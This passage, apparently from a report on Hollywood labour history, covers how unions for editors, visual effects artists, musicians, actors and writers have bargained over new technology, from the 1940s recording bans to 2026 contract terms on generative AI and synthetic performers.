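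A larger union also had to represent groups whose interests could conflict. For example, when a picture assistant adds temporary sound, the work stays within the union but may no longer go to a sound editor. *Motion Picture Editors Guild Treatment of the Film Sound Membership* argues that the union protects its sound workers too little and helps to keep their status low. This criticism helps balance the favourable account of the mergers, which comes mostly from the union's own magazine, although the magazine also published the assistants' complaints about overwork and unpaid overtime.

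The union's training gave members a better chance of doing the new work, but it did not guarantee them enough colleagues or an editor with time to teach them. Heselov was still asking in the early 2010s whether studios would provide the staff that the new methods required, which suggests that the contract had not settled staffing.

### AI tools in the editing room

AI first spread in editing rooms through tasks that assistants and sound editors already did. Avid surveyed 120 of the roughly 1,200 members of American Cinema Editors, an honorary society, and found that 77.5% used AI in their work. *好萊塢剪輯師近八成已導入 AI 自動聽打與降噪成主力工具* (林, 2026) reported that 60% used it to transcribe speech, 55% to clean up sound and 39.2% to search for shots. Only 7.5%, or nine people, were interested in using it to assemble shots or make a rough cut.

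Avid sells AI editing tools, so it had a commercial interest in the survey. The respondents were established editors, whose jobs may be safer than their assistants'. One of them, Molly Shock, said face recognition and faster searches gave her more time for detailed work. She also said editors felt they had to adapt because jobs were scarce. They wanted a say in how productions used AI, she said, so that they would not become mere software operators.

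Around 2009, software from iZotope let sound editors remove a noise from dialogue without replacing the word, but they still had to judge how much to take out. One longtime sound editor said in 2024 that newer AI programs let somebody with almost no training get much the same result, according to the *New York Times* article reprinted by Artdaily. If that is generally true, experienced sound editors will be easier to replace even if the union keeps jurisdiction over the work.

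The major editing programs now do more than transcribe speech and remove noise. Avid (2026) added a feature to Media Composer that switches between cameras according to who is speaking and cuts where speech begins or ends. *Avid Moves Into the AI Age With Its Ready to Play* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company released a tool, built with Google's Gemini, that generates placeholder shots, catalogues clips and tries out visual changes. *Avid's Ready to Edit Brings AI to Media Composer* (Kurz, 2026) reports that an editor can keep working while footage is missing.

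Avid's competitors are also adding AI tools. Adobe has put video, music and sound generation into its Premiere editing program. In *Adobe MAX 2026*, Beier (2026) considers these tools most useful before the final cut. DaVinci Resolve, which combines editing with colour grading, has new assistants that automate repetitive tasks. In *How AI assistants are speeding up post production*, Priestley (2026) reports that Resolve's makers say the assistants leave creative decisions to editors.

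Placeholder shots may follow the same course as temporary sound. Once directors and producers get used to seeing a complete scene, they may expect one in every version, and somebody will have to generate and correct the missing shots. Editors could then spend part of the time they save on this new work.

A good automatic first cut would threaten editors more directly. Thomas Moore, the television editor who feared losing a third of his workdays, spent about a week and a half on the first cut of an episode and two to three weeks on revisions. The first cut therefore took 33% to 43% of his time, so his estimate was reasonable if software could do the whole first cut. Few editors in Avid's survey wanted such a tool, but IATSE's 2024 contract lets producers require editors to use AI.

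Assistant editors could lose work sooner than editors, because transcribing, labelling and finding footage are a large part of their job. When faster loading saved time in the early 2010s, some producers saw a reason to hire one fewer assistant. If producers respond the same way to automatic labelling, today's editors could keep their jobs while fewer assistants get the chance to succeed them.

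## Visual effects and work outside union contracts

Film editors stayed in their union when computers arrived because their employers had signed its contracts, but most digital effects artists worked for companies that had not. Curtin (2018), in *VFX Labor Unrest Points to Broader Trends in Hollywood*, estimates that effects grew to a third of production spending on major studio films. Yet effects artists were among the few groups in Hollywood without a union.

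### From studio departments to independent companies

Until the 1970s, effects artists typically joined the crew of a particular film or worked in a studio's own effects department, according to the Visual Effects Society's *The State of the Global Visual Effects Industry 2013* (2013). They used miniatures, models and masks, and most belonged to the unions for props or camera crews.

Studios were closing their effects departments around the time of *Star Wars* (1977), and some productions set up temporary crews instead. *Working directly for the studios* (Effects Corner, 2011), written by a veteran of the *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* effects crew, says the studio paid that crew directly. After *Star Wars*, artists began opening independent companies that offered salaried jobs. As computers replaced models, these companies hired young people with technical backgrounds, who fitted none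 of the unions' craft categories. Curtin adds that few of them worried about insurance or job security in the 1990s.

Some effects companies did have union contracts. In StudioDaily's *Scott Ross on Globalization and Other Thoughts* (2013), Scott Ross describes George Lucas's Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), which he ran before co-founding the non-union Digital Domain, as a union shop. IATSE also had an agreement with The Secret Lab, a Disney effects company formerly called Dream Quest. A contract published by The Animation Guild (2026), the IATSE local for animation workers, includes letters from January 2000 about that agreement.

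But the unions had to organise each company separately. Steve Kaplan, an organiser for the Animation Guild, said it took five years to organise Nickelodeon's computer animation unit, even though the rest of the studio was already unionised. Disney's purchase of Pixar didn't bring Pixar's artists under Disney's union contracts either.

### Fixed prices and changing shots

An effects company usually bids a fixed price for an agreed number of shots before filming starts. This made sense in the early 1980s, when the technology limited what a director could ask for. Later, directors could ask for almost anything and change their minds late in production, but the contracts still included no payment for cost overruns. ACM SIGGRAPH's *What's Wrong With the Visual Effects Industry* quotes John Hughes, founder of the effects company Rhythm & Hues, who pointed out that studios wouldn't let a director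 film for a week or two and then demand a new set.

Curtin puts Rhythm & Hues' profit margin at 3% to 5%. On a $10 million job, that is a profit of $300,000 to $500,000. Unpaid changes that added 6% to the company's costs would have turned the job into a loss.

Effects companies accepted these terms because more than 500 of them were competing for work from six major studios. Ross recalled that Digital Domain priced the effects for *Titanic* at about $27 million, but the production had budgeted around $18 million. He took the job because he thought losing it would put his company out of business.

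Ross argued that a union contract would make this worse, since a union shop costs more to run and studios could turn to cheaper companies abroad. Kaplan disagreed. He pointed out that commercials, music videos and low-budget films operated under union contracts, some with reduced benefits, and thought effects companies could do the same.

The figures support Ross for companies that would have had to pay full benefits. Kaplan put the health and pension contributions at about $8 an hour, or $16,000 for a 2,000-hour year, which was 18% of the average effects salary of $89,000. If wages made up half the cost of a $10 million job, the contributions would have added about $900,000, at least 1.8 times the expected profit. The added cost would have been lower for a company that already provided health insurance.

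Effects companies had no association like the AMPTP to stop them undercutting one another. Ross once brought several of them together to discuss forming an association, and Kaplan said every executive came with a lawyer.

### Subsidies and the move abroad

Visual effects companies in Los Angeles originally had an advantage because they were close to the studios. By the 2000s, fast internet connections let artists in other countries deliver shots just as easily, and governments were offering studios money to send work there.

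Curtin puts Canada's tax break at 33% of effects costs. If companies in Vancouver and Los Angeles both bid $10 million, the Vancouver work would cost the studio only $6.7 million. A Los Angeles company with a 5% margin could cut its price only to $9.5 million without losing money. Subsidies could outweigh even very low wages elsewhere, and Ross said London was cheaper for a studio than Mumbai.

Effects companies opened branches in places that offered subsidies, and many artists followed. VFX Voice's *The Global Reach of Visual Effects Today* calls the resulting life "nomadic". More than 500 artists worked on *Life of Pi* (2012), and 47% of them were outside Los Angeles, mostly in India.

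Some artists asked the US government to impose import duties on subsidised effects to make them more expensive. Daniel Lay, who led the effort, said the legal work would have cost about $1 million over two years. The campaign couldn't raise the money.

Vancouver provides the best evidence of what employers do when a contract covers only their own staff. Around 2006, the in-house effects crew on *Battlestar Galactica* asked IATSE's Vancouver local for help with pay and long hours. The local negotiated for them, and its agreement covered in-house effects crews. Dusty Kelly, an official of the local, said producers soon began subcontracting the work, as the agreement allowed. Subsidies were also drawing effects companies to the city, so the union terms may not have been the only reason for the change.

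### The bankruptcy of Rhythm & Hues

Rhythm & Hues made most of the effects in *Life of Pi* and had a reputation as one of the best employers in the business. Its pay and benefits were well above the industry norm. In 2012 Fox and Universal cut back on films with many effects, and the company's revenue from studio films fell from roughly $90 million a year to $18 million.

At a margin of 3% to 5%, the company would have made a profit of $2.7 million to $4.5 million in a normal year. Paying 718 employees the industry's average salary would have cost about $64 million a year, so a year's profit would have covered two to four weeks of wages.

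In February 2013, Rhythm & Hues filed for bankruptcy and laid off 254 of those 718 employees, according to *Why are digital video effects artists angry at hollywood*. About ten days later, *Life of Pi* won the Academy Award for visual effects. Nearly 500 effects artists protested in Hollywood that night, some demanding their "share of the Pi". The film had taken more than $600 million at the box office, but Rhythm & Hues had no share in the profits.

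Earlier, Hughes had told his employees he was willing to talk to a union, but they declined out of loyalty to him. During the bankruptcy, more than enough of them signed union cards for the Animation Guild to start seeking a contract, but by then there was no stable company to sign one. Prana Studios, backed by Bollywood investors, bought the business.

A union probably wouldn't have saved Rhythm & Hues. Kaplan himself thought so, and blamed Hughes for expanding too far. The Visual Effects Society reported that some people in the industry also saw management problems at the company. It concluded that unions could give artists benefits that followed them from job to job, but couldn't give effects companies a steady supply of work. Those benefits would still have helped the 254 people who lost their jobs.

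### What the Animation Guild won on AI

Many computer animators, whose work required much the same skills as visual effects, already had a union. The Animation Guild represents more than 6,000 artists, technicians, writers and production workers. Its *Contracts & Wages* lists a master agreement, separate contracts for studios such as Walt Disney Animation Studios and Nickelodeon, and others for individual shows such as *The Simpsons*. DreamWorks Animation (2026) based its first contract for production staff on the master agreement.

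Union coverage depends more on the employer than on the craft. Under the Disney Animation contract, compositors and lighting artists have earned at least $64.93 an hour since November 2026. An artist doing the same job at an independent effects company may have no union minimum.

The Animation Guild's 2024 master agreement entitled members to notice of AI use and to consultation, and raised wages by 7%, 4% and 3.5%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024). When consulted, members can suggest alternatives to generative AI. The Disney Animation contract, signed in September 2025, contains similar terms. An employer must give written notice to anyone it may require to use generative AI, but can still require them to use it.

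The Disney contract also provides for meetings with the union at least twice a year, if the union asks. At these meetings the company must identify significant AI tools, in use or planned, that may affect employees. The agenda may also include AI's effect on entry-level hiring. The union can send up to eight people, who must sign confidentiality agreements. The meetings could give the Guild early warning of job losses, but the agreements may make it harder to warn members.

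*3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract* reported that three members of the Guild's negotiating committee opposed the 2024 deal. One critic, the director Michael Rianda, wanted staffing minimums to protect crews from AI, as well as stronger limits on outsourcing. Cartoon Brew reported that the Guild won minimums for writers but not for its other crafts.

Another critic, the series creator Matt Braly, warned that a studio could give a storyboard artist an AI-generated script and expect the artist to fix it for no extra pay. The Disney contract does little about this. It requires the company to tell animation writers when it asks them to base a script on AI-generated material, but it doesn't require the company to tell storyboard artists.

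The Guild's leaders replied that contracts alone could not solve the problem, which also required legislation and tax incentives for human-made work. The deal passed with 76.1% of the vote. Cartoon Brew treated the opposition as unusually high, since 99% of WGA voters had approved their 2023 contract. But the writers, unlike the animators, had been on strike for months.

### The Marvel, Disney and Avatar contracts

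In August 2023 a large majority of Marvel's 52 on-set effects workers asked IATSE to represent them. In *The famously overworked visual effects workers behind the Marvel movies just voted*, Morris (2023) called this the first such effort by effects professionals, overlooking earlier efforts at ILM and by the *Battlestar Galactica* crew. The Marvel workers then voted unanimously to join, and Disney's effects workers voted to join a month later. The effects crew of the *Avatar* films followed in January 2024.

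Winning the contracts took longer. The *Avatar* crew ratified theirs in February 2025 and the Marvel and Disney workers that May, according to The A.V. Club's *At long last, Marvel and Disney VFX workers ratify first union contract*. The Marvel ratification came 21 months after the original request.

The *Avatar* contract goes further on technology. IATSE (2025) reports that it uses the AI language from the union's Basic Agreement, which covers work that employees do with AI but lets a producer require them to do it. The contract also includes displacement pay, preferential hiring on future *Avatar* films, and protections against technological change and subcontracting. Justin Meade, a continuity manager on the crew, welcomed "better protections against outsourcing our work" in a statement IATSE released.

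IATSE's *Highlights of Marvel and Disney Visual Effects (VFX) Agreements* (2025) lists overtime, rest periods, minimum rates and protection from unfair dismissal, but does not mention AI or subcontracting. The summary may omit some terms, but the union would probably have advertised a strong AI clause, as it did for *Avatar*.

All these contracts cover only artists whom Marvel, Disney or the *Avatar* production employs directly, according to Laughing Place's *VFX Workers from Disney, Marvel, and "Avatar" Ratify First Union Contracts*. Those artists are a small part of the workforce. Marvel's crew of 52 and the *Avatar* crew of roughly 90 together number fewer than a third of the artists who worked on *Life of Pi*. A studio can therefore improve conditions for its own effects crew while outside companies make most of the shots on much worse terms.

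### Pay and benefits with and without a contract

Union and non-union effects work differ most clearly in benefits. Marvel and Disney now pay the industry's health and pension plans about $13 for every hour worked, or about $26,000 for a 2,000-hour year. A single worker pays no premium for health insurance, and a worker with two or more dependants pays $50 a month. Artists keep building up these benefits when they move to another employer that pays into the plans, but not when they take a job at a non-union effects company.

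Curtin found that many visual effects artists worked long hours without overtime pay, health insurance or sick days. *Effects Artists of the World Unite* reported 18-hour days and penalties of thousands of dollars for leaving before a project was finished. By contrast, the Marvel and Disney contracts require pay for all hours worked, overtime pay and compensation for missed meal breaks. These terms make long days more expensive for the studio but don't prevent them.

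Survey evidence is weaker. The Visual Effects Society drew on an online survey of artists around the world that received more than 600 responses, but it described the survey as non-scientific. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and differences between countries could easily hide the effect of a union contract. Kaplan knew artists whose pay had fallen from $75 an hour to $55, and others who now earned $35 or $40, but the pay of people he knew can't show how much wages fell across the industry.

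### Buying generative video from outside

A studio can license generative video software for its own employees, or it can buy finished shots from another company. IATSE's 2024 AI terms clearly apply to union members who use the software. If an outside company has no union contract, its employees can generate the same shots without those terms. The experience of effects artists suggests that studios will buy more work from such companies if it is cheaper and union contracts allow it.

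Union members could be affected too, under the Disney Animation contract. The company can require employees to use an AI system's output, and the contract's AI article doesn't limit where that output comes from. An artist could spend the day correcting images that an outside company had generated, and the contract would cover only the corrections.

Unions can reach suppliers by restricting subcontracting, as the *Avatar* contract does, or by organising the suppliers' workers. They can also negotiate rules about the finished film. For example, the Disney contract excludes AI-generated text from decisions about a writer's credit if the company supplied the text to the writer, regardless of who generated it. A payment that a studio owed whenever a film contained a certain kind of AI material would also apply regardless of who generated the material.

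Outsourcing could weaken proposals to make AI more expensive. Hannan (2026) argues in *AI & the Film Industry* that IATSE should make using AI cost as much as not using it, and should demand staffing minimums in its next negotiations. Suppose a scene costs $100,000 to make conventionally and $40,000 with AI. A $60,000 charge on AI work by the studio's employees would remove the saving. But if an outside company sold the same scene for $50,000 and the charge didn't apply, the studio would save $50,000 by sending the work out.

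The known arrangements between studios and AI companies provide only limited evidence on whether studios are using them to avoid union terms. In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom AI model on its film and television library for the studio's film-makers to use. If union members use the model, their contract applies. The deal therefore resembles buying new equipment more than hiring an effects company, and it does not show that Lionsgate was avoiding union terms.

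The Argentine Netflix series *El Eternauta* is a closer match. In July 2025 Netflix said the series contained the company's first finished footage made with generative AI, a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. The production made the shot with Eyeline, an effects group Netflix owns, and Netflix said this was ten times faster than using conventional tools. IATSE's West Coast agreement does not cover an Argentine production, so its AI terms would not have applied. But the series was always going to be made in Argentina, so this isn't evidence that Netflix moved the work to escape a contract.

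The Animation Guild's master agreement expires on the same day as the Basic Agreement, in July 2027. According to Hannan, Los Angeles County lost more than 35% of its production jobs between October 2022 and February 2026. These losses may make IATSE members more determined to restrict outsourcing in the next negotiations, but they also make a long strike harder for them to afford.

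## Payment when recorded or synthetic work replaces live work

A union that cannot block a technology can still ask for a share of the money companies earn or save by using it. The AFM won such a payment from record companies in the 1940s, and the unions' later claims have mostly followed one of two designs.

A residual goes to the person whose performance or script the employer reuses, while a trust fund payment goes into a common fund for a group of workers, most of whom had no part in the work being sold. Suppose a union has 10,000 members, and 300 of them make recordings that bring in $300,000 a year for musicians. Residuals would pay $1,000 to each of the 300 and nothing to the other members, while a fund that divided the money evenly would pay every member $30.

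Residuals don't help a musician whose cinema orchestra closed before anyone recorded her. A fund can pay her, but most of the money then goes to people other than those who made the recordings. The 9,700 members who don't record can easily win a fund if the whole union votes, but the 300 recording musicians can abolish it if only they vote.

### The recording ban of 1942–44

James Petrillo, by then the AFM's national president, ordered members to stop making records from August 1, 1942. He had tried this in Chicago in 1937 and 1938, when an 18-month ban cost his local's members about $250,000 in wages. His main target was radio, where music filled nearly three-quarters of airtime and more than half of that music came from recordings.

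The ban was unpopular. In a Gallup poll late that summer, 73% of respondents wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo and 12% did not. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law but lost, because the courts considered the ban a labour dispute.

In February 1943 the union proposed that companies pay a fee on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to support musicians they had never employed. Leiter explains that they could wait because they had stockpiled recordings before the ban, and a wartime shortage of shellac, the material records were made of, limited how many they could press anyway. Some companies recorded singers with vocal backing instead of instruments, until Petrillo warned the leading singers to stop. The British musicians' union helped him by blocking exports of records to the United States.

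Decca signed in September 1943, and most other companies gradually followed. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year. They were affiliated with the CBS and NBC radio networks and feared a royalty on records would lead to a similar demand on broadcasting. The National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work in June 1944, and President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply that October. Petrillo refused, saying he would not give the last companies better terms than the others had accepted.

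Competition from Decca, rather than the union's demands, led Columbia and RCA Victor to agree to the royalty in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. Sales had begun to recover once the government allowed companies more shellac, and Decca was recording almost all the new songs. The violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor and signed with Decca, and other artists seemed likely to follow.

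### What the royalty fund paid for

The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or 0.7% to 2.5% of the price. About 600 companies eventually paid it, contributing more than $4.5 million under contracts that ran to the end of 1947. The union spent nearly all of the money on free concerts in places such as schools and veterans' hospitals. The concerts provided more than 450,000 single engagements, at an average cost of about $10 each.

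Most of the money went to places where little recording was done. In the first allocation, most locals received $10.43 per member. The three largest received that amount for their first 5,000 members and $2 for each additional member. A local with 15,000 members would have received $72,150, or $4.81 per member. Time's *The Pied Piper of Chi* reported that most of the money was spent outside New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and that the spending helped Petrillo keep his members loyal.

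The union defended paying people who had not made the records. When critics compared the fund to the coal miners' new welfare fund, the musicians replied that a piece of coal burns only once, but a record can play thousands of times. They argued that a musician who makes a record may therefore be helping to put other musicians, or himself, out of work.

Real Life's *Stars and Strikes* quotes the historian Michael James Roberts, who sees arrangements like the AFM's fund as making employers bear the social costs of new machines. The fund did this only to a small extent. An allocation of $10.43 was less than a fifth of an average theatre musician's weekly earnings in the late 1920s.

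The fee also fell on the wrong companies if the aim was to discourage replacing live music with recordings. About 80% of records went to homes, 19% to jukeboxes and 1% to radio stations. A station might buy one copy and play it for months instead of hiring a band, but it paid nothing into the fund, and record prices did not rise. The union charged the record companies because they were the ones that needed its members.

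### Taft-Hartley and the independent trustee

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which also restricted standby pay, required employers and unions to share control of welfare funds equally. It allowed the money to benefit only employees of the companies that paid into the fund. The AFM ran its fund alone, and most of the musicians the fund helped had never worked for a record company.

The recording contracts expired at the end of that year, and Petrillo began a second ban on January 1, 1948. The large companies were better prepared this time, with enough unreleased material to last several years, although they lacked recordings of new songs. Imported records and bootleg sessions in which musicians played under false names weakened the ban. Petrillo agreed to negotiate in September, and the major companies signed on December 14.

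The new Music Performance Trust Fund paid for the same kind of free concerts, but the union no longer controlled the money. The companies appointed the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, and the Secretary of Labor would choose his successors. Musicians did not have to belong to the union to be hired. The rule about employees apparently did not apply, because the fund's stated purpose was to benefit the public. The Attorney General and the Labor Department's solicitor accepted the arrangement because the trustee did not represent the union.

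The companies agreed to pay between 1% and 2.5% of the retail price of each record. Petrillo therefore kept the payment at about the same level by giving up control of the money. Rosenbaum ran the new fund much as the union had run the old one. The change in the law made less difference to unemployed musicians than it first seemed to.

### The revolt in Los Angeles

The record companies had put new money into the fund, but in 1955 Petrillo began adding money that had previously gone to individual musicians. Studio musicians received reuse payments for films shown on television until June 1955, according to *Atkinson v. Superior Court In and For County of Los Angeles*, a ruling in the musicians' later lawsuits. The AFM and the employers then agreed to send the money to the trust fund.

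The fund was growing quickly. Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956) reported that it would distribute nearly $4 million over the next 12 months. Divided equally among the union's 260,000 members (TIME's figure), that would have been about $15 each. The rebels in Los Angeles's Local 47 complained that Hollywood musicians were the main contributors and got too little back. According to Broadcasting Telecasting, they pointed out that old films on television had become the fund's biggest source of money.

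Cecil Read, a trumpeter and the local's vice president, appealed to the AFM's executive board in January 1956 and lost. In February, members voted at a meeting to suspend the local's president, who had sided with Petrillo, and replace him with Read. The AFM appointed the labour lawyer Arthur Goldberg to investigate. Variety's *Labor Referee Recommends Expulsion Of Read, Anti-Petrillo Coast Leader* (1956) reported that Goldberg recommended expelling Read from the union.

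The musicians also filed four lawsuits seeking $15 million, according to Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016), which quotes Petrillo calling them "those selfish Hollywood musicians". In November 1957 the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's courts could hear their claims even though the fund's trustee was in New York. It did not decide who should get the money. The U.S. Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 1958 in *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc., et al. v. Atkinson et al*.

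Petrillo had a reasonable case, because each old film shown on television filled time that a station might otherwise have given to live performers, many of them far from Hollywood. But he asked recording musicians to pay for the lost work out of their own earnings, while the studios paid no more than before.

The studio musicians were a small minority in the national union and could do little inside it, but only people who worked in the studios could vote in the July 1958 election. Read's Musicians Guild won and dropped the levy on producers. In the 1960s the AFM and the record companies began dividing the record royalty between the trust fund and the musicians who had made the recordings.

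### The strikes of 1960

The Screen Actors Guild had chosen residuals from the start. Its members already received payments for films reused on television, and the Guild distributed about $3.9 million from December 1953 to July 1957. Actors could see this money growing quickly, as the monthly total rose from about $11,000 in July 1954 to $152,000 in July 1956.

But the major studios refused to make similar payments when they sold their cinema films to television, arguing that they had already paid people for the work. Actors and writers replied that the films were earning money in a new market, and that a station showing an old film had less need of a new programme. The writers went on strike in January 1960 and the actors in March. Universal accepted the principle of residuals before the other major studios, much as Decca had broken with the other record companies.

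The actors settled in April and the writers in June. Both won residuals when cinema films made from 1960 onwards were shown on television. The actors gave up their claim to residuals on films made between 1948 and 1960, and in return the studios paid more than $2 million to help start a pension and health plan.

The actors' settlement combined residuals for individual performers with a pension and health plan. An actor in a 1961 film received a payment when it was shown on television, while the star of a 1955 film received nothing for that film but might get help from the plan if they qualified. Some older stars resented this for years. For a performer with few famous films and no health insurance, the plan may have been worth more than residuals.

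Studios still pay film crews for reuse as a group. They put a share of reuse revenue into the crews' pension and health plans rather than paying residuals to individual crew members. This avoids having to decide how much of a film's later earnings to credit to, for example, the person who lit one scene.

### The home-video formula

The 1960 agreement gave writers 1.2% of the fee a television company paid to show a film. Video cassettes created another market, and in the 1980s the studios got the unions to accept a much smaller payment for cassettes. The writers' percentage was higher, but it applied to only 20% of the distributor's revenue. The studios said the other 80% covered the cost of making and selling the tapes.

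Suppose a distributor sells one disc to a shop for $15. The writers' payment is based on 20% of this, or $3. The film's credited writers together receive 1.5% of the $3, or 4.5 cents. At the television rate of 1.2% on the full $15, they would receive 18 cents, four times as much.

The writers' percentage rises to 1.8% after the first $1 million of counted revenue, or about 333,000 discs at this price. If the film sells 500,000 discs, the writers receive $15,000 on the first million and $9,000 on the remaining $500,000. Their $24,000 total is 0.32% of the $7.5 million in sales. The cast's percentages are three times the writers', but more people usually share the money.

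When cassettes were expensive to make, the unions accepted a formula that counted only 20% of the revenue when calculating residuals. DVDs later cost much less to make, but the studios kept the formula, and the writers failed to change it even with their 2007–08 strike. Because old terms carry over into new contracts, a discount for an expensive new technology can last long after the technology becomes cheap.

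### The fee for synthetic performers in commercials

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract is the closest modern equivalent to Petrillo's fund. It covers synthetic performers, which are computer-made and not replicas of any particular person. If an advertisement contains both a synthetic performer and a human principal on camera, the producer owes 1.5 times the session fee, which is the basic payment for a performer's working day. The producer also owes any use and holding fees a human would have earned. The money goes to the union's benefit funds, which provide health insurance and pensions (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

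A residual would be hard to pay for a synthetic performer, because there is no identifiable person behind it. Under the contract, however, a performer whose digital replica appears in an advertisement generally receives at least 1.5 session fees, and also receives the use and holding fees.

The contract is meant to remove the savings from using synthetic performers, but it may remove only some of them. Suppose the session fee is $800 and the use fees for a year on streaming services are $10,000 for an on-camera principal. Before benefit contributions, a human at the minimum rates would cost $10,800 and a synthetic performer $11,200. If the human could negotiate twice the minimum, the synthetic performer would cost about half as much. The producer might also save on travel, wardrobe and shooting days.

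When an advertisement has no human principal on camera, the producer must bargain with the union over a contribution instead of paying the fixed charge. Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*, describe the contribution as an amount, "if any". They represented the advertisers, so they had reason to read the clause narrowly. If producers can regularly negotiate a contribution below the fixed charge, the contract could encourage some of them to replace a whole cast instead of one actor.

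Another clause bars producers from using synthetic performers mainly to save money on hiring people. A producer who does so owes the benefit funds what a human would have earned. The union could find it hard to prove that saving money was the main reason, because a producer can usually give a creative reason as well.

The advertisers accepted these terms without a strike. The deal also benefited them by keeping fees for national network and cable advertising at their 2022 rates and letting producers use an advertisement for 24 months instead of 21. The synthetic performer fee was also easy to write into the contract because advertisers already paid performers by session and by use.

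### The "Tilly Tax"

SAG-AFTRA wanted to introduce a similar charge in film and television. The A.V. Club reported in January 2026 that the union hoped to make synthetic performers as expensive as real ones. People called the idea the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised computer-made actress. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said in March that "the economic incentives" should "drive work for humans", according to Fortune (2026).

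Under the proposal, a production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that the AMPTP would not consider the proposal because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. That explanation came only from the studios' side, and they may also have disliked the cost. But it fits their position in 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that they told the writers it was too early to deal with AI and preferred to wait until 2026.

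The 2026 contract instead requires producers to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer in a human role. Producers also agree to use one only if it brings "significant additional value". If a producer breaks these terms, the union can seek damages in arbitration. The damages may exceed a human performer's pay, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Crabtree-Ireland argues that studios will avoid synthetic performers partly because they can't predict what an arbitrator would decide. That may be true, but a fixed charge would have raised money even when a studio followed the rules.

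The studios agreed to pay more for some digital replicas of identifiable performers, but the union won no payment for performers in general. If a performer already had a replica made by someone other than the producer, the old contract let the performer and producer negotiate any price for using it. The new contract sets the day performer's rate as the minimum and provides residuals if a human giving the same performance would have earned them.

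### Scripts licensed for AI training

The 2023 WGA contract did not stop studios from using scripts they owned to train AI systems that produce new writing. The WGA reserved the right to argue that such training was already illegal or broke the contract.

The 2026 contract requires a studio to tell the WGA when it sells a training licence. The studio must then meet the union, if asked, to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026), but the contract does not guarantee writers any payment. SAG-AFTRA accepted a very similar clause for performances a month later.

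The WGA clause requires a studio to give notice only when an unaffiliated company pays it for a licence to train an AI system that is commercially available to the public, and only if the training is meant to create new outputs. A studio that trained its own system would not have to give notice. The clause probably does not cover Lionsgate's custom model from Runway either, because that model is not for public use. The WGA keeps its separate right under labour law to request information it needs to enforce the contract.

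The writers gained much more in the kinds of payments the studios were already making. According to the Writers Guild of America, the companies agreed to an estimated $280 million in new health fund contributions over four years. The bonus for successful streaming programmes rose from 50% to 75% of the relevant residual. Health funding was one of the WGA's main goals in these talks, so the training clause may be weak partly because writers needed health funding more urgently.

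### Why some unions got paid

The musicians in 1944 and the actors and writers in 1960 stopped work that employers needed for new products, and they held out until one company settled before its competitors. Getting one company to settle first is harder now because the major studios bargain together through the AMPTP. The WGA and SAG-AFTRA reached agreements in 2026 without striking, so they didn't test the studios' resolve over AI payments.

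The earlier payments also came out of existing sales. A record company knew how many discs it had sold, and a television station paid a definite fee for a film. In 2026 there was much less to measure in film and television. A union can set a rate before anyone uses a technology, but it has to persuade employers to accept an unknown cost, and its members may prefer to strike for something they need immediately.

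The size of the charge probably mattered too. The record royalty took at most 2.5% of the price, so a company could pay it and still make nearly as much money. The "Tilly Tax" would, by design, have taken the whole saving on an actor's pay. Advertisers accepted a charge of this kind, which suggests studios could as well. But the advertisers had won concessions elsewhere and could avoid the fixed amount by using no human principals.

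Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers who want a share of the fees from licensing those scripts for AI training have to get it through their contract. Actors and writers did not own the films in 1960 either, but they won residuals in their contracts because the studios needed them to make more films.

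## Consent, notice and limits on synthetic performers

Unions have bargained over whether a studio may use a performance at all, as well as over the residuals and trust funds that apply after it has been used. Film actors first tried to negotiate such limits in 1929, when studios were claiming broad rights over their voices.

### Voice rights and the Equity campaign

*Labor Troubles* describes a typical contract of the time, which Carroll Nye signed for *The Squall* (1929). The contract let the producer record and reproduce his voice in any form, and call him back for any number of retakes without further pay. Studios could also make actors film trailers and do sound tests without pay.

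Sound let studios replace an actor's voice with someone else's. In *Weary River* (1929), Johnny Murray sang for the star, Richard Barthelmess, who moved his lips on camera. Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union, demanded that studios get an actor's consent before using a voice double. It also wanted a 48-hour week, extra pay for retakes and trailers, and a closed shop.

In mid-June 1929 Equity called for a slowdown and threatened a general strike. Frank Gillmore, its executive secretary, claimed that the campaign had brought in 1,000 new members. Ten weeks later Cecil B. DeMille, who led the producers' association, said that Hollywood was making more films than ever and that the danger of a strike had passed. Both men had reasons to exaggerate, but Equity did not get the closed shop it wanted.

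The campaign's main weakness was that few important stars supported it. Studios could easily replace minor actors, so Equity needed the stars audiences paid to see, but they could already negotiate good terms for themselves. Ethel Barrymore, John Gilbert and Conrad Nagel all criticised Gillmore and opposed a strike. Gilbert belonged to Equity but said he felt loyal to "the men who have assisted me so greatly". Nagel, who chaired Equity's Los Angeles chapter, went over to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences and chaired its actors' committee.

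In 1927 the studio head Louis B. Mayer promoted the Academy, now best known for the Oscars, partly to counter the unions. It arbitrated disputes between studios and their actors, writers and directors, and it ultimately answered to the industry's leaders. Many people therefore saw it as a company union, one that employers sponsor to keep an independent union out. Nye's contract had a rider stating that the Academy had approved its terms.

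Producers could use the Academy to make concessions without recognising Equity. In January 1930 a group of non-Equity actors began meeting producers informally to revise the 1927 standard agreement. The producers eventually accepted many of Equity's demands, including a 12-hour break between calls, though *Labor Troubles* does not list consent to voice doubles among them. The producers seem to have objected less to such terms than to an independent union that could enforce them. Equity had suspended 200 to 300 members during the campaign, and when it offered to take them back, only 11 applied.

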